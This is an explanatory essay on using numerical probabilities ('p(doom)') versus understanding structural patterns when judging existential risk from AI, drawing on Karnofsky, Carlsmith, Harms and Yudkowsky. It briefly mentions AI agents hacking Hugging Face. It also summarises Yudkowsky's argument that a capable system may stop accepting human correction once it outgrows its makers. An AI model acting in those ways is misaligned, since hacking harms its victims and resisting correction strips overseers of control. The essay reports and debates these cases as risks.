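# Numerical probabilities and the grasp of patterns in judging risk from advanced AI

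## What a credence is and why its use for AI risk is disputed

People who study the risk from advanced AI disagree about how large it is and how to judge it. One researcher might say there is a 10% chance that AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. His colleague might reply that she can explain step by step why building such systems goes wrong, and that a number adds nothing to the explanation. The two may be equally worried, but he will change his mind when evidence changes his estimate, and she will change hers when someone finds a flaw in her explanation. They can therefore argue for a long time without either offering what the other is asking for.

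The terms used in this dispute come from probability theory and forecasting research. Most of them are easiest to learn from ordinary cases like the weather.

### Degrees of belief

A credence is a degree of belief in a statement, expressed as a number from 0 to 1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Representations of Belief* gives the example of Sophia, who believes to degree 0.55 that tomorrow will be sunny in Vienna. Her credence would be 1 if she were certain of sunshine and 0 if she were certain of the opposite. The 0.55 describes Sophia's state of mind, not a count of sunny days, though she may well have looked at such a count before settling on it.

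One way to measure a credence is to offer a bet. Suppose a ticket returns $1 if tomorrow is sunny and nothing otherwise. If Sophia will pay at most 55 cents for it, her credence that tomorrow will be sunny is 0.55. The method fails when the stakes are too large for her or when she cares about the outcome itself, so the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats the price as a measurement of the credence, not as the credence itself. The method is especially unsuited to extinction, because nobody would be left to collect. Even a person who is 90% sure that humanity will die out has no reason to pay one cent for a ticket that returns $1 if it does.

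On the dominant theory, credences should obey the laws of probability, so credences in a statement and in its denial should add up to 1. Suppose someone gives 0.6 to rain and 0.6 to no rain. He will pay 60 cents for a ticket that returns $1 if it rains, and another 60 cents for a ticket that returns $1 if it doesn't. He spends $1.20 and gets back $1, so he loses 20 cents whether or not it rains. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book, and many take the certain loss as a sign that something is wrong with the beliefs behind the bets. But the argument only constrains how credences relate to each other, so a person who gives extinction 0.01 and survival 0.99 is as safe from a Dutch book as a person who gives them 0.95 and 0.05.

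### How evidence changes a credence

Bayes' rule governs how a credence should move when evidence comes in. It is simplest in terms of odds, which compare the credence that a claim is true with the credence that it is false. A credence of 0.2 corresponds to odds of 1 to 4. The rule is then:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are those held before seeing the evidence, and the posterior odds are those held after. The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. The rule follows from the definition of conditional probability, under which the probability of a claim given some evidence is the probability of both divided by the probability of the evidence. Dividing this expression for the claim by the same expression for its denial cancels the probability of the evidence and gives the rule.

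Say a woman goes to bed thinking there is a 0.2 chance of rain overnight, and wakes to find the street wet. She thinks the street would be wet with probability 0.9 if it had rained and 0.15 if it hadn't, since the city washes some streets at night. The likelihood ratio is 0.9 divided by 0.15, which is 6. Multiplying her initial odds of 1 to 4 by 6 gives 6 to 4, so her credence in rain is now 0.6. Her neighbour agrees with her except that he had given rain only a 0.05 chance, or odds of 1 to 19. The same wet street raises his odds to 6 to 19, a credence of 0.24.

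So two people can agree completely about what happened and still end up far apart. They can also disagree about the likelihood ratio, which is often the problem in the case of AI. In 2026, for example, AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Someone who would expect such break-ins whether or not AI ends in catastrophe has a likelihood ratio near 1 and should barely change her odds of catastrophe. If she thinks they are three times as likely in a world where AI does end in catastrophe, she should triple those odds. Bayes' rule doesn't determine which ratio is right. Each comes from a prior picture of how AI systems behave, and some people conclude that the argument should be about that picture.

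### Keeping score

A forecaster is well calibrated when events to which she gives a 70% probability happen about 70% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. Calibration alone is a weak test. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who gives a 30% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated, but her forecasts don't help anyone decide which days to carry an umbrella.

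The Brier score is a stricter measure. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome across all the forecasts. An outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not.

| Forecast | Stated probability | Outcome | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain on Monday | 0.9 | 1 | 0.01 |
| The train is on time | 0.7 | 1 | 0.09 |
| The home team wins | 0.6 | 0 | 0.36 |

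The mean of the three is 0.46 ÷ 3, or about 0.15. Lower scores are better, with 0 perfect and 1 the worst possible. Answering 0.5 to everything gives 0.25, and the forecaster who says 0.3 every morning gets 0.21 in the long run. Because the errors are squared, forecasters expect the best score when they announce the probability they actually believe. A forecaster who believes an event has probability p but announces q expects a score of p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q², which is smallest when q equals p.

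Philosophers use this squared gap in a second argument for the probability laws, which does not involve betting. The man who gave 0.6 to rain and 0.6 to no rain has squared gaps that sum to 0.52 whether or not it rains. If he had given 0.5 to each, the sum would have been 0.50 either way. So he could have known, before learning the weather, that his beliefs were further from the truth than they needed to be.

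All of this requires forecasts that somebody can eventually check. The psychologist Philip Tetlock noticed that expert forecasters were often too vague for anyone to hold them to account. According to Harford (2026) in *The problem with P(doom)*, Tetlock's remedy was to tie each forecast to an objective measure, set a deadline and wait. Harford adds that when the forecast is the death of all humans, waiting is "not wholly satisfactory as a tactic". If humanity is still here at the deadline, a forecaster who said 0.1 would score 0.01 and one who said 0.001 would score almost 0. Both scores are excellent, and one event cannot show which forecaster reasoned better.

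### Inside view, outside view and structural patterns

Forecasters distinguish two ways of arriving at a probability. Suppose a health ministry wants to know whether bacteria resistant to a new antibiotic will appear within five years of its release. One official lists ten earlier antibiotics, finds that resistance appeared within five years for eight of them (the figures are invented), and starts from 0.8. The ten drugs are his reference class, a set of past cases similar enough to the present one to supply a starting frequency. He is taking the outside view, which means judging from similar past cases or from what other informed people think. A microbiologist takes the inside view, which means judging from her own causal account of the case at hand. She studies the drug itself and says 0.4, because it attacks a part of the cell that bacteria cannot easily alter.

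Both methods can go wrong, because the official's answer depends on which drugs he includes in the list, and the microbiologist may have missed a way for the bacteria to become resistant. Most people combine the two, and the result can be far from either answer. In June 2024, Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate whose work on neural networks underlies current AI, said that his independent impression of the risk from AI was above 50%, but that his estimate was 10 to 20% once he took other people's opinions into account.

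An evolutionary biologist could tell the ministry that wherever organisms reproduce, vary in ways they pass on, and face something that kills most but not all of them, the descendants of the survivors take over. This holds for bacteria and antibiotics, insects and pesticides, and weeds and herbicides. It is a structural pattern, meaning a regularity said to hold for a whole class of systems whatever their details. The biologist can expect resistance sooner or later without a list of past drugs and without knowing which gene will be responsible, but she cannot get the ministry's five-year figure from the pattern alone.

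People dispute whether anyone has found such a pattern for AI. In *Shah and Yudkowsky on alignment failures* (2022), a log of written conversations from November 2021, Rohin Shah and Eliezer Yudkowsky argue over a candidate. Shah is an AI safety researcher, and Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley. Developers can train an AI system safely only on tasks where it is too weak to do much damage. Yudkowsky expects that when such a system moves on to powerful tasks, its skill at planning will carry over but its willingness to let humans correct it will not. Shah sees no particular reason for the system to be safe, but no huge reason for it to be unsafe either, and he wants to know why Yudkowsky expects the failure so strongly.

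Richard Ngo, another researcher in the conversations, had asked for advance predictions, made before the evidence is known, to help tell a crisp abstraction from an evocative metaphor. Yudkowsky thought this was the wrong test, as Shah and Yudkowsky record. He argued that nobody asked Newton to prove that calculus was impressive mathematics, and that the sensible question was whether the planets moved as his equations required. Ngo answered that calculus is so clearly defined that it leaves little room for confusion, and that he could not yet say the same of Yudkowsky's abstraction.

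### "P(doom)" and the numbers people give

A person's credence that AI will cause an existential catastrophe is informally called "p(doom)". The term seems to have started with a sceptic. L'Express' *La probabilité que l'IA détruise l'humanité* relays a *New York Times* account that traces it to a Boston programmer in 2009. The programmer, Tim Tyler, asked in a comment on the discussion site LessWrong why p(doom) had been so consistently overestimated. He meant the end of the world in general, and suspected that frightening people was good marketing. In 2010 he applied the term to AI, suggesting that MIRI, which then had a different name, was a poor source for estimates of doom because it depended on donations for preventing it.

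Shah used the term on 6 November 2021 in his conversation with Yudkowsky. He remarked in passing, without explaining it, that one point about how programmers would react to warning signs might matter for p(doom). It is unclear whether he got the term from Tyler, even indirectly. The term became widely used after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and by September 2026 it was in the headlines. On 8 September Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, wrote on X that AI could kill all humans and that "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade". The next day, in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, Scribner (2026) reported a rise in questions about p(doom).

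Other recent estimates range from well above Hubinger's to well below it. Nate Soares of MIRI, asked in October 2026 whether humans might be gone in ten years, answered "More than 50% that we don't have a decade", according to Business Today's *'AI could end humanity in...'*. In December 2024, Hinton gave a 10 to 20% chance of extinction within thirty years. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, put the risk below 0.01% in April 2024.

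Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher who helped develop the method of training chatbots on human feedback, has described the risk from AI in several ways. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that in September 2026 he spoke of a "meaningful risk" of irreversibly losing control in the very near term. That month he also gave a figure of 15% over three years. By November he was speaking of something like a coin flip, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Le « parrain » de l'intelligence artificielle met en garde contre un risque* (2026). The coin flip was for a takeover, in which AI systems decide what happens on Earth in place of humans. It also assumed that laboratories build as fast as they can and nobody intervenes, so he may not have changed his mind.

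Speakers differ in this way over what "doom" means and when it would happen, so their figures are not strictly comparable. The figures are still far apart. LeCun puts the odds below 1 in 10,000, and Soares puts them above even. If both meant the same event, moving from LeCun's view to Soares's would take evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 10,000. That is equivalent to four independent pieces of evidence, each ten times likelier if the catastrophe is coming than if it is not. Hinton told the BBC that 10% was "not unreasonable" and, in the same interview, that nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate.

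People have drawn four conclusions from this. Some hold that one should state a probability anyway and revise it as evidence arrives, because stating a number commits a person to a claim that others can compare and challenge. Yudkowsky and others who reason like him hold that one should first understand why systems of this kind tend to go wrong, and that a number produced without that understanding is worth little. Others think that people should believe or doubt whole models, meaning connected accounts of how part of the world works that yield many predictions, and that credences in single statements are by-products of these models. A fourth group, looking at how governments use such figures, holds that extinction probabilities have no place in policy as long as nobody can show where they come from. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, objects that Hubinger's 10% sounds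 scientific but has no data behind it.

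## The case for stating probabilities

People who put a number on extinction mostly accept Shendruk's point that no body of data supports it, but they argue that describing the risk in words hides more than a rough number does. The philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog put the risk at 2.6% in his review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and Soares. Max Harms, an alignment researcher at MIRI, replied to the review and quoted him agreeing that things were "very dire", a description that people who are nearly certain of catastrophe also use.

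The phrase "serious risk" can describe very different probabilities. Someone who estimates 0.5% and someone who estimates 50% can both use it in good faith, and a listener won't learn that their estimates differ by a factor of a hundred. A landlord told that his building has a serious risk of fire this year needs the inspector's figure to decide whether he should buy extinguishers, as he should at 0.5%, or move the tenants out, as he should at 50%.

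### Karnofsky's "Bayesian mindset"

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell and now works on safety policy at Anthropic, made the general case for numbers in *Bayesian Mindset* (2021). He uses the phrase for the habit of making decisions by writing down how probable each outcome is and how much one values it. Suppose travel insurance costs $10 and has a 1% chance of recovering a $500 fare. The policy is worth 1% of $500, or $5, so he would not buy it.

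Several theorems motivate the practice of stating probabilities. They show, from different assumptions, that a person either chooses as if she were maximising expected value (the average value of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities) or chooses in some way that looks odd. She might, for example, pick vanilla over chocolate until the shop adds strawberry, and then pick chocolate. But the theorems only concern what people choose, not whether they should write numbers down. Karnofsky sees a large gap between the theorems and the practice he recommends, and his reasons for recommending it are mostly practical.

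One reason to state probabilities is that numbers separate disagreements about facts from disagreements about values. Karnofsky watched a debate in the House of Representatives in which a Democrat spoke of families in need and a Republican spoke of garnishing the wages of future generations. He could not tell whether they disagreed about what the spending would do or about who it was more important to help. Arguments about slowing down AI have the same problem. If two people both put the chance of catastrophe at 5% but differ over how much future generations matter, evidence about AI will do little to resolve their disagreement. It could help a great deal if they care about the same things but one puts the chance at 1% and the other at 40%.

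To get a number, Karnofsky first restates an opinion as a prediction he could check. "This bill is bad for America" might become "there will be a debt crisis, a recession or inflation above 3% within two years". Then he imagines a ticket that pays $100 if the event happens. For fully self-driving cars on sale by 2030, he noticed that he would never pay $80 for the ticket or sell it for $20, so his credence was between 0.2 and 0.8, and 0.5 was an acceptable starting point before any research. For AI, the method suits only events short of extinction, such as whether AI systems can do a certain job by a certain year.

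Stating probabilities also lets forecasters build a track record. Karnofsky reports that most people start out badly overconfident but become calibrated fairly quickly with training. He also cites the blogger Scott Alexander, whose yearly predictions about world events, his own life and other topics are well calibrated, although he seems to make them without much data. This is some evidence that intuitive probabilities can be informative, but it comes from questions that resolve within about a year.

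Numbers also let people compare very different harms. In February 2021, when Karnofsky was deciding whether to see two friends indoors, he estimated his chance of catching Covid there at 1 in 2,000. He estimated the harm of an infection in days of life.

| Result of infection | Probability | Equivalent days lost | Expected days lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 1 in 500 | 18,250 | 36.5 |
| Something as bad as losing a year | 10% | 365 | 36.5 |
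| Something as bad as losing two weeks | 50% | 14 | 7 |
| No great trouble | about 40% | 0 | 0 |

The total is 80 days. A 1 in 2,000 chance of losing 80 days is an expected loss of about an hour, so he should go if he would give up an hour of life for the visit.

A funder can compare AI with other dangers in the same way. Suppose she gives AI a 5% chance of causing an existential catastrophe this century and engineered pandemics 0.5%, and thinks $100 million would cut either risk by a hundredth. The money would reduce the risk from AI by 0.05 percentage points, or the risk from pandemics by 0.005. If she decided that pandemic work was twenty times as effective per dollar as she had thought, the reduction for pandemics would rise to 0.1 points, twice that for AI. All of these inputs are guesses, and she may have little faith in them. But she has to send the money somewhere, and if she knows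 only that both risks are serious, she can't tell which guess her decision depends on.

Karnofsky calls himself an enthusiastic advocate of the mindset, but he thinks it is a young idea with a thin track record and the wrong tool for many people. He also worries about what he calls modesty probabilities. People often give an unlikely event 1% or 10% because they don't trust themselves to go lower, even when it seems almost impossible to them. The same 1% for AI risk could come from someone who examined the arguments and found them weak or from someone reluctant to sound too sure.

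Karnofsky adds that some sound judgements are hard to turn into forecasts. An experienced manager who hears of a plan to give one employee two bosses may expect it to go wrong because successful organisations rarely work that way, but be unable to say in advance how it will fail. Karnofsky thinks the mindset has sometimes led him to give such judgements too little weight. The manager's judgement resembles the kind Yudkowsky claims to have about AI.

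### Knowing what game it is

The Violet Hour, a blog about how effective altruists reason, discusses the gulf that Karnofsky admits. Its post *Probabilities, Prioritization, and Bayesian Mindset* uses the example of a poker game. A player who knows the game benefits from calculating probabilities. If she holds two cards, neither of them an ace, four of the 50 cards she can't see are aces, so an opponent with two cards has at least one ace with probability 1 − (46/50 × 45/49), or about 16%. A player who had never heard of card games could also attach credences to her muddled guesses about what is going on and play the move that looked best, but almost anyone in her place would first ask what the rules were.

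The standard arguments for obeying the laws of probability assume an agent whose list of possibilities is already complete. Most people thinking about AI do not have a complete list. The Violet Hour essay uses the theory of the second best, a result from economics, to show that they should not necessarily get as close to the ideal as they can. When one condition for the best outcome cannot be met, meeting the others as closely as possible may make things worse. So a person with a poor list of possibilities might do better to spend time improving the list than refining the numbers on it.

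According to the essay, to justify relying on long-range probabilities we need forecasters who do well on near-term questions, an explanation of why they do well, and a reason to think that the distant events work in a similar way. Its author doubts that most forecasts of when human-level AI will arrive meet this standard, and would rather hear a concrete account of how such AI might come about.

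The essay also considers the reply that people setting priorities already weigh stakes against likelihood in a fuzzy way, so making the probabilities explicit should improve their reasoning. Its author likes the argument but thinks it works only for people who are confident that they have the main considerations in view. That seems right, but if people without that confidence have to make decisions anyway, they may as well know how unsure they are.

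### Predictable updating

Probabilities can also be checked against each other long before they can be checked against events. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who has studied AI risk for the funder Open Philanthropy, worked out one such check in a 2023 essay on predictable updating. He had noticed that each impressive new AI system made people more worried, even those who had fully expected AI to improve. He suspected that many of them, himself included, were making a mistake.

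The check is that a coherent person's present credence equals the average of the credences she expects to hold later, weighted by how likely she is to hold each of them. This follows from the laws of probability. Carlsmith's example concerns GPT-6, which was then hypothetical. Suppose someone gives an 80% chance that GPT-6 will be "scary smart". If it is, her credence in catastrophe will be 50%, and if it isn't, 10%. Her credence today should then be:

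0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.42

This rule allows a Bayesian to predict the direction in which her mind will probably change, though it is commonly misread as ruling this out. The woman in the example has an 80% chance of raising her estimate by 8 percentage points and a 20% chance of lowering it by 32. The rule requires only that the expected rise equal the expected fall, and here both are 6.4 points.

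A person who thinks AI will probably turn out fine can still expect to grow more worried for a while. Carlsmith credits the researcher Katja Grace with the example of a boat on a river. There is an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead, and if there is one, a 10% chance that it is big enough to kill, so the risk of death is 8%. If there is no waterfall, there will be a sign one mile ahead. The boatman expects not to see a sign, and when he doesn't, his estimate will rise to 10%. Someone who thinks advanced AI is likely but carries a small risk is in the same position. But the boatman's estimate should rise by only two percentage points. If it jumps to 50% when the sign fails to appear, something other than the missing sign has changed it, or his earlier estimate was wrong.

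The rule limits how likely someone can think it is that her credence will rise sharply. Suppose she thinks there is a one-in-four chance that she will later give catastrophe a credence of 20%. That possibility contributes 0.25 × 0.20 = 0.05 to the average of her possible future credences. The others can't be below zero, so her credence today must be at least 5%. If it is 1%, she should think there is at most a one-in-twenty chance that it will ever reach 20%. In general, nobody should think it more than 50% likely that their credence will double, or more than 10% likely that it will grow tenfold.

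People who dismiss the risk should account for the chance that they will later change their minds. A person might put the risk of catastrophe below one in a thousand because no leading scientific journal has published the argument for it. If he thinks there is a 10% chance that such a paper will appear and move him above 1%, he should already be above one in a thousand. Carlsmith applies the same reasoning to the philosopher David Thorstad, who once put the risk at 0.00002%, or one in five million. At that level, Thorstad should see at most a one-in-ten-thousand chance of ever reaching 0.2%. Thorstad has since called his figure too generous, and he also doubts that estimating AI risk is methodologically sound. Carlsmith suspects that this doubt matters more than the figure. The same reasoning applies to pessimists. A person who is 99.99% sure of catastrophe should see at most a 1% chance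 of ever falling to 99%.

### When the gut lags behind the argument

Carlsmith thinks people make this mistake because they can accept an argument without feeling that it is about the real world. Young men sometimes said sincerely, before going to war, that the trenches would be terrible, and were still shocked by them. Everyone knows that they will die, but many people still learn something when a doctor gives them a few months to live, even though the scan only confirms what they already believed.

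In 2023 researchers put 25 AI agents into a small simulated town, where the agents spread invitations to a Valentine's Day party and turned up for it. When Carlsmith read the paper, he felt more inclined to believe that he was living in a simulation himself. But a friend had told him months earlier that such simulations were coming, and he had not doubted it. If someone is 95% sure that they will see a piece of evidence, seeing it can multiply their credence in any claim by at most 1/0.95, or about 1.05. The paper should therefore barely have changed his view, and he concluded that his gut feeling had not reflected what he already knew.

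The same lag can distort a stated probability. Suppose the person considering GPT-6 relies on her intuition before meeting the system, and says she would give catastrophe only a 20% chance if it were scary smart. On that condition, a ticket that pays $100 in a catastrophe would be worth $20 to her, so she agrees to sell one for $30 if GPT-6 turns out to be scary smart. (The example assumes that someone could still pay after a catastrophe.) When she meets the system and sees that it is scary smart, her intuition adjusts and her credence jumps to 50%. The ticket is now worth $50 to her, but she has to sell it for $30.

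In 2021 Carlsmith published a report that multiplied the probabilities of several steps and arrived at a 5% chance of catastrophe from AI by 2070. He had put the chance that AI systems of the dangerous kind would exist by then at 65%, which implied a risk of about 8% (5 ÷ 65) if they did. But when he imagined facing machines better than people at science, strategy and persuasion, he expected to be much more frightened than an 8% risk would warrant. He soon more than doubled his estimate.

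The averaging rule only helps a person who trusts the credences she expects to hold. Someone with a phobia of flying can predict that a crash will seem much more likely once she has boarded, but she shouldn't raise her estimate now, because she knows that the later one will be less accurate. Carlsmith generally trusts his future self, who will have seen more, and he says he would defer just as readily if that self turned out to be calmer. He admits that this is a judgement call, and someone who thinks that AI demonstrations frighten people out of proportion could reasonably decide not to defer.

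The rule is also a weaker test of other people's reasoning than it first looks. In *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why*, Robins (2026) explains why his figure had risen from 3.38% in a little over a year. When his figure was 3.38%, he should have put the chance of it ever reaching 17.42% at no more than 19%. Things with a 19% chance happen often, so the rise alone doesn't show that he reasoned badly. It would look worse if a whole group had moved that far on news they all said they expected.

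Carlsmith warns against relying too heavily on the arithmetic. He imagines a questioner who asks for the probability that the next president will be a potato, is told one in 10^50 and then one in 10^40, and accuses the person answering of being a bad Bayesian. Nobody has a worked-out set of expectations about potatoes, and many small probabilities for AI may be no better founded. He would also rather people said "oops" than kept a new estimate low to match an old one. The check can show that two estimates are inconsistent, but not which one is wrong.

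His own worry swings from day to day. Sometimes he can't see how things could go well, and sometimes the argument for catastrophe seems strangely specific to him. Regular swings are unlikely for someone who follows the rule. A rise from 20% to 30% should have at most a two-in-three chance, and a fall from 30% back to 20% at most seven in eight, because the credence in survival then rises from 70% to 80%. Ten such round trips in a row should have less than half a percent chance. Grace suggests that people can keep only part of their evidence in mind at once. If so, the number someone gives depends partly on what she happened to be thinking about that day, and stating it to a decimal place adds no information.

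### An objection from another Bayesian

In 2026 Harms, the MIRI researcher who answered Bentham's Bulldog, called P(doom) a "dumb meme". He makes bets and uses prediction markets nearly every day, but he objects to what happens when people exchange this particular number, though he takes the risk from AI seriously. He fails when he tries to tell a concrete story in which superintelligence goes well without assuming some mysterious breakthrough, and he says that in this sense his P(doom) is 100%. It falls a good deal once he allows for his own ignorance.

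People mean different things by "doom". Harms has met people who put their P(doom) near zero even though they think AI might kill 99.999% of humanity, because they expect it would keep a few thousand people for science or for trade with aliens. Isaac King (2024), in *Stop talking about p(doom)*, adds that some people mean only the chance of dying if superintelligence is built. Someone who puts superintelligence this century at 20%, and death given superintelligence at 50%, could honestly answer either 10% or 50%. Harms doesn't mind a vague statement like "I'm worried about AI", because listeners know they have learned little from it, but someone who hears "40%" may wrongly think she has understood.

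He also argues that averaging people's numbers counts the same evidence more than once. When a crowd guesses how many beans are in a jar, the average is often good because the errors are independent and tend to cancel. But suppose the first person writes 1,000, and an expert who was about to write 5,000 sees it and sensibly writes 3,000 instead. Their private opinions average 3,000, but their written guesses average 2,000. The first person's opinion now has three quarters of the weight, because it makes up all of the first answer and half of the expert's. The same distortion can affect estimates of AI risk. Hinton already took other people's opinions into account in his figure of 10 to 20%, so averaging it with theirs counts those opinions twice.

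Harms would rather people exchanged likelihood ratios. He imagines a man called Gloomer, who starts with odds of 99 to 1 that humanity will go extinct in his lifetime, only because he has a gloomy temperament. Gloomer then learns of a promising technique that solves part of the problem of making AI safe, and his odds fall to 9 to 1. Asked for his P(doom), he says 90%, which sounds dreadful even though he has just found 11-to-1 evidence against extinction (99 ÷ 9).

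The same conversation can move a listener in opposite directions, depending on what she takes from it. Suppose she starts at even odds and has not heard of the technique. If she averages her 50% with Gloomer's 90%, she goes up to 70%. If she accepts his evidence instead, her odds fall to 1 to 11, or about 8%. To use his ratio, she has to trust his reading of the technique and must not have already taken the technique into account. She can check both by asking him questions, but there is nothing to check in his temperament.

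Harms's remaining complaint is that giving a single number treats the future as something to watch rather than decide. A husband who tells his wife that they have an 8% chance of divorcing within five years may raise the chance by saying so. She might answer with 14%, and he might then revise his own number upwards. Harms thinks leaders do something similar when they announce that they don't expect rival companies or countries to slow down, because listeners will conclude that the leaders won't slow down either.

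Low numbers can mislead too. Harms has met people whose P(doom) is low because they assume that humanity will see the danger and stop in time. One such person might give catastrophe an 80% chance if companies race ahead and a 2% chance if they are careful, and think care 95% likely. Her overall figure would be 0.05 × 80% + 0.95 × 2%, or about 6%. Someone who hears only the 6% may conclude that care is unnecessary, when her estimate is low only because she expects it. Giving the two conditional figures would avoid this.

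Some readers replied that hardly anyone can noticeably change the probability of extinction, so a private person can estimate it much as she would the weather. That is a fair answer for a private person acting alone, but it works less well for a head of government, the chief executive of an AI company, or a large group of people whose choices tend to be correlated.

### What one bit is worth

Liron Shapira, who hosts the podcast *Doom Debates* and asks nearly every guest for a P(doom), conceded part of this. If most people's answers fell between 10% and 90%, he wrote, it would be a waste to argue over 30% or 70%. But more than a third of his guests either get stuck on what a probability is or give a figure like 0.1%. He therefore treats the question as yielding about one bit of information, equivalent to a yes-or-no answer about whether a guest is in the middle range or very confident one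 way or the other. His own figure, given in *Living with a 50% P(AI Doom)*, is in the middle of the range.

Shapira's best example is a debate between the physicist Max Tegmark and the policy writer Dean Ball. He found their disagreement over policy much clearer once Tegmark had put the probability of doom above 90% and Ball had put it below 0.1%, and he thinks these estimates largely explain their policies. They may, but someone who dislikes regulation for other reasons also has a motive to find the risk small, and the figures alone can't show whether the estimate or the policy view came first. They do show that the two men were not mainly arguing about the cost of regulation. The gap is so large that different definitions of "doom" are unlikely to account for all of it.

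*In partial defence of p(doom)* describes a practical use for these numbers. Its author asks employees of AI companies for their estimates. If someone says less than 1%, the author explains the basic arguments. If someone says 80%, they discuss what a person in that position ought to be doing. The author's own figure is about 80%, and the author admits to being uncalibrated, but the figure only has to start a conversation about reasons. The author also concedes that the phrase "p(doom)" encourages people to copy one another's estimates, but says they would do this without explicit numbers too.

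Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, granted to Harms in person that the phrase was vague and unsophisticated, but said it was catchy enough to make people consider existential risk, which most would otherwise ignore. He also asked whether Harms objected to election prediction markets. Harms agreed that more people should be thinking about the risk, but thought that other prompts, such as published scenarios and charts of AI progress, could achieve that. Election markets didn't bother him because people weren't using them to talk past each other.

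When asked for a better question, Harms suggested "How worried are you that superintelligent AI could wipe out human civilization?" This specifies the catastrophe, but the answer will probably be "very", and Bentham's Bulldog, whose estimate is 2.6%, could give that answer as easily as Tegmark, whose estimate is 90%. Harms doesn't object to a number at that point, provided both people know what it measures. Karnofsky would ask for the same thing, since his method begins by settling what one would expect to observe.

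## The case for understanding the pattern first

A person who plays chess against a strong modern program can be sure of losing, although she can't predict which move will beat her or how long the game will last. Yudkowsky and Soares think something similar holds for superintelligence, meaning an AI system far better than people at every kind of thinking. They believe that building one with present methods would lead to human extinction, but they don't claim to know when or how.

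### A machine nobody needs to inspect

Yudkowsky's usual comparison is with a perpetual-motion machine. Suppose an inventor shows an engineer a wheel with hinged weights around its rim. The weights swing outwards on the side going down and fold inwards on the side going up, so the falling side always seems to have more leverage. The inventor says the wheel will turn for ever and grind corn as well.

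Without measuring the hinges, the engineer reasons that every weight is back where it started after one full turn. A one-kilogram weight releases 9.8 joules of energy when it falls a metre, and lifting it back takes 9.8 joules whatever path it follows. Gravity therefore adds no energy over a full turn, while friction and grinding the corn use some up, so the wheel loses energy with each turn and will stop. If the inventor comes back with a second set of weights, she can give him the same answer without examining them, because her argument doesn't depend on how the hinges work.

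She can't tell him how long the wheel will turn without studying the bearings, which he may know more about than she does. She also can't dismiss everything that looks like perpetual motion. In the 1760s the London jeweller James Cox built a working clock that needed no winding because it drew its energy from changes in air pressure. She should therefore hear out an inventor who can say where the energy comes from.

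Yudkowsky thinks most proposals for making superintelligence safe leave the underlying problem unsolved. In 2008 he described researchers who respond to the problem by saying they will test their system and correct whatever goes wrong. He replied that many bad plans work while the system is less capable than its makers and fail only after it has overtaken them, when nobody can correct it any more. Adding another test doesn't prevent that kind of failure.

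However, he doesn't claim the certainty of physics. He told Ngo in 2021 that they wouldn't be debating if this were a matter of thermodynamics. He said that without a detailed formal theory that had already made correct predictions, he could only report how things looked and watch for a miracle.

### What makes knowledge deep

The idea goes back to Yudkowsky's 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson over whether AI would suddenly start improving itself very fast. Hanson argued from historical growth trends. Yudkowsky distrusted this approach, and one of his examples was Moore's law, the doubling of computing power every couple of years. He didn't object to extending the graph from 2008 to 2015. But he argued against extending it past the point where much faster machines take over the engineering, because the doubling depends partly on how fast human engineers think.

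Economists had made this mistake with inflation. For years, high inflation in the United States had coincided with low unemployment. When the Federal Reserve let inflation rise to reduce unemployment further, employers and workers came to expect the inflation, and the relationship broke down. Robert Lucas argued in 1976 that the relationship had never been basic enough to survive a change of policy.

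Yudkowsky concluded that the method should fit the problem. Engineers can calculate a moon rocket's path before anyone has flown one, because they understand each part precisely. Someone guessing when she will finish her Christmas shopping should ask when she finished last year, because people who picture their shopping trips in detail become too optimistic. When the causes have changed, he thought, neither method works. One can then only picture the new causes and draw rough conclusions where the evidence heavily favors one side. For example, he thought he might be able to say that progress would speed up at some point, but not that its doubling time would halve.

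In 2021 Adam Shimi, an alignment researcher, went back through thirteen years of this writing to work out what Yudkowsky meant by calling some reasoning deep. On his reading, what he calls deep knowledge is a causal explanation that is much shorter than the facts it explains and lets a person derive them without adding anything. For example, an engineer can use the conservation of energy, which fits in one sentence, to work out why the wheel stops, how high a pendulum swings and how fast a dropped stone lands. Moore's law is just as short, but it only summarises a graph. Shimi compares people who rely on such a trend to a diner who has enjoyed the same dish twenty times without knowing what makes it good. She expects to enjoy it again, but she can't tell whether a new cook will make a difference.

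Deep knowledge in this sense mostly helps people rule out possibilities. Suppose a physicist faces a million possible laws, all equally likely. To raise the right one to a credence of 10%, she needs evidence with a combined likelihood ratio of about 111,000. Going from 10% to 80% takes a further ratio of only 36. So she needs most of the evidence before the law even seems worth an experiment, and Yudkowsky complains that the usual rules of science don't cover how to get that far. If she rules out every law but one, she has also found the right one.

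She may only think she has eliminated them. Ngo pointed out that people easily overrate a theory that fits old data elegantly, which is why he wanted predictions in advance. One reader of Shimi's account complained that Yudkowsky tells people they must do the homework before they can understand, and also that he can't say what the homework is. To this reader it amounted to "Trust me." Shimi answered that one can check the explanation by asking which past successes it is supposed to cover, whether they follow from it, and whether it excludes anything when applied to a new problem.

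A physics textbook does this for energy in a chapter, but it is much harder to do for intelligence. Yudkowsky says he trusts a complicated argument more when a simple one gives mostly the same answer. For his views on self-improving AI, the simple argument is "Smart minds build even smarter minds." That is easy to remember, but nobody could use it to work out how much smarter the new minds would be or how soon they would be built.

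### The dispute over Einstein

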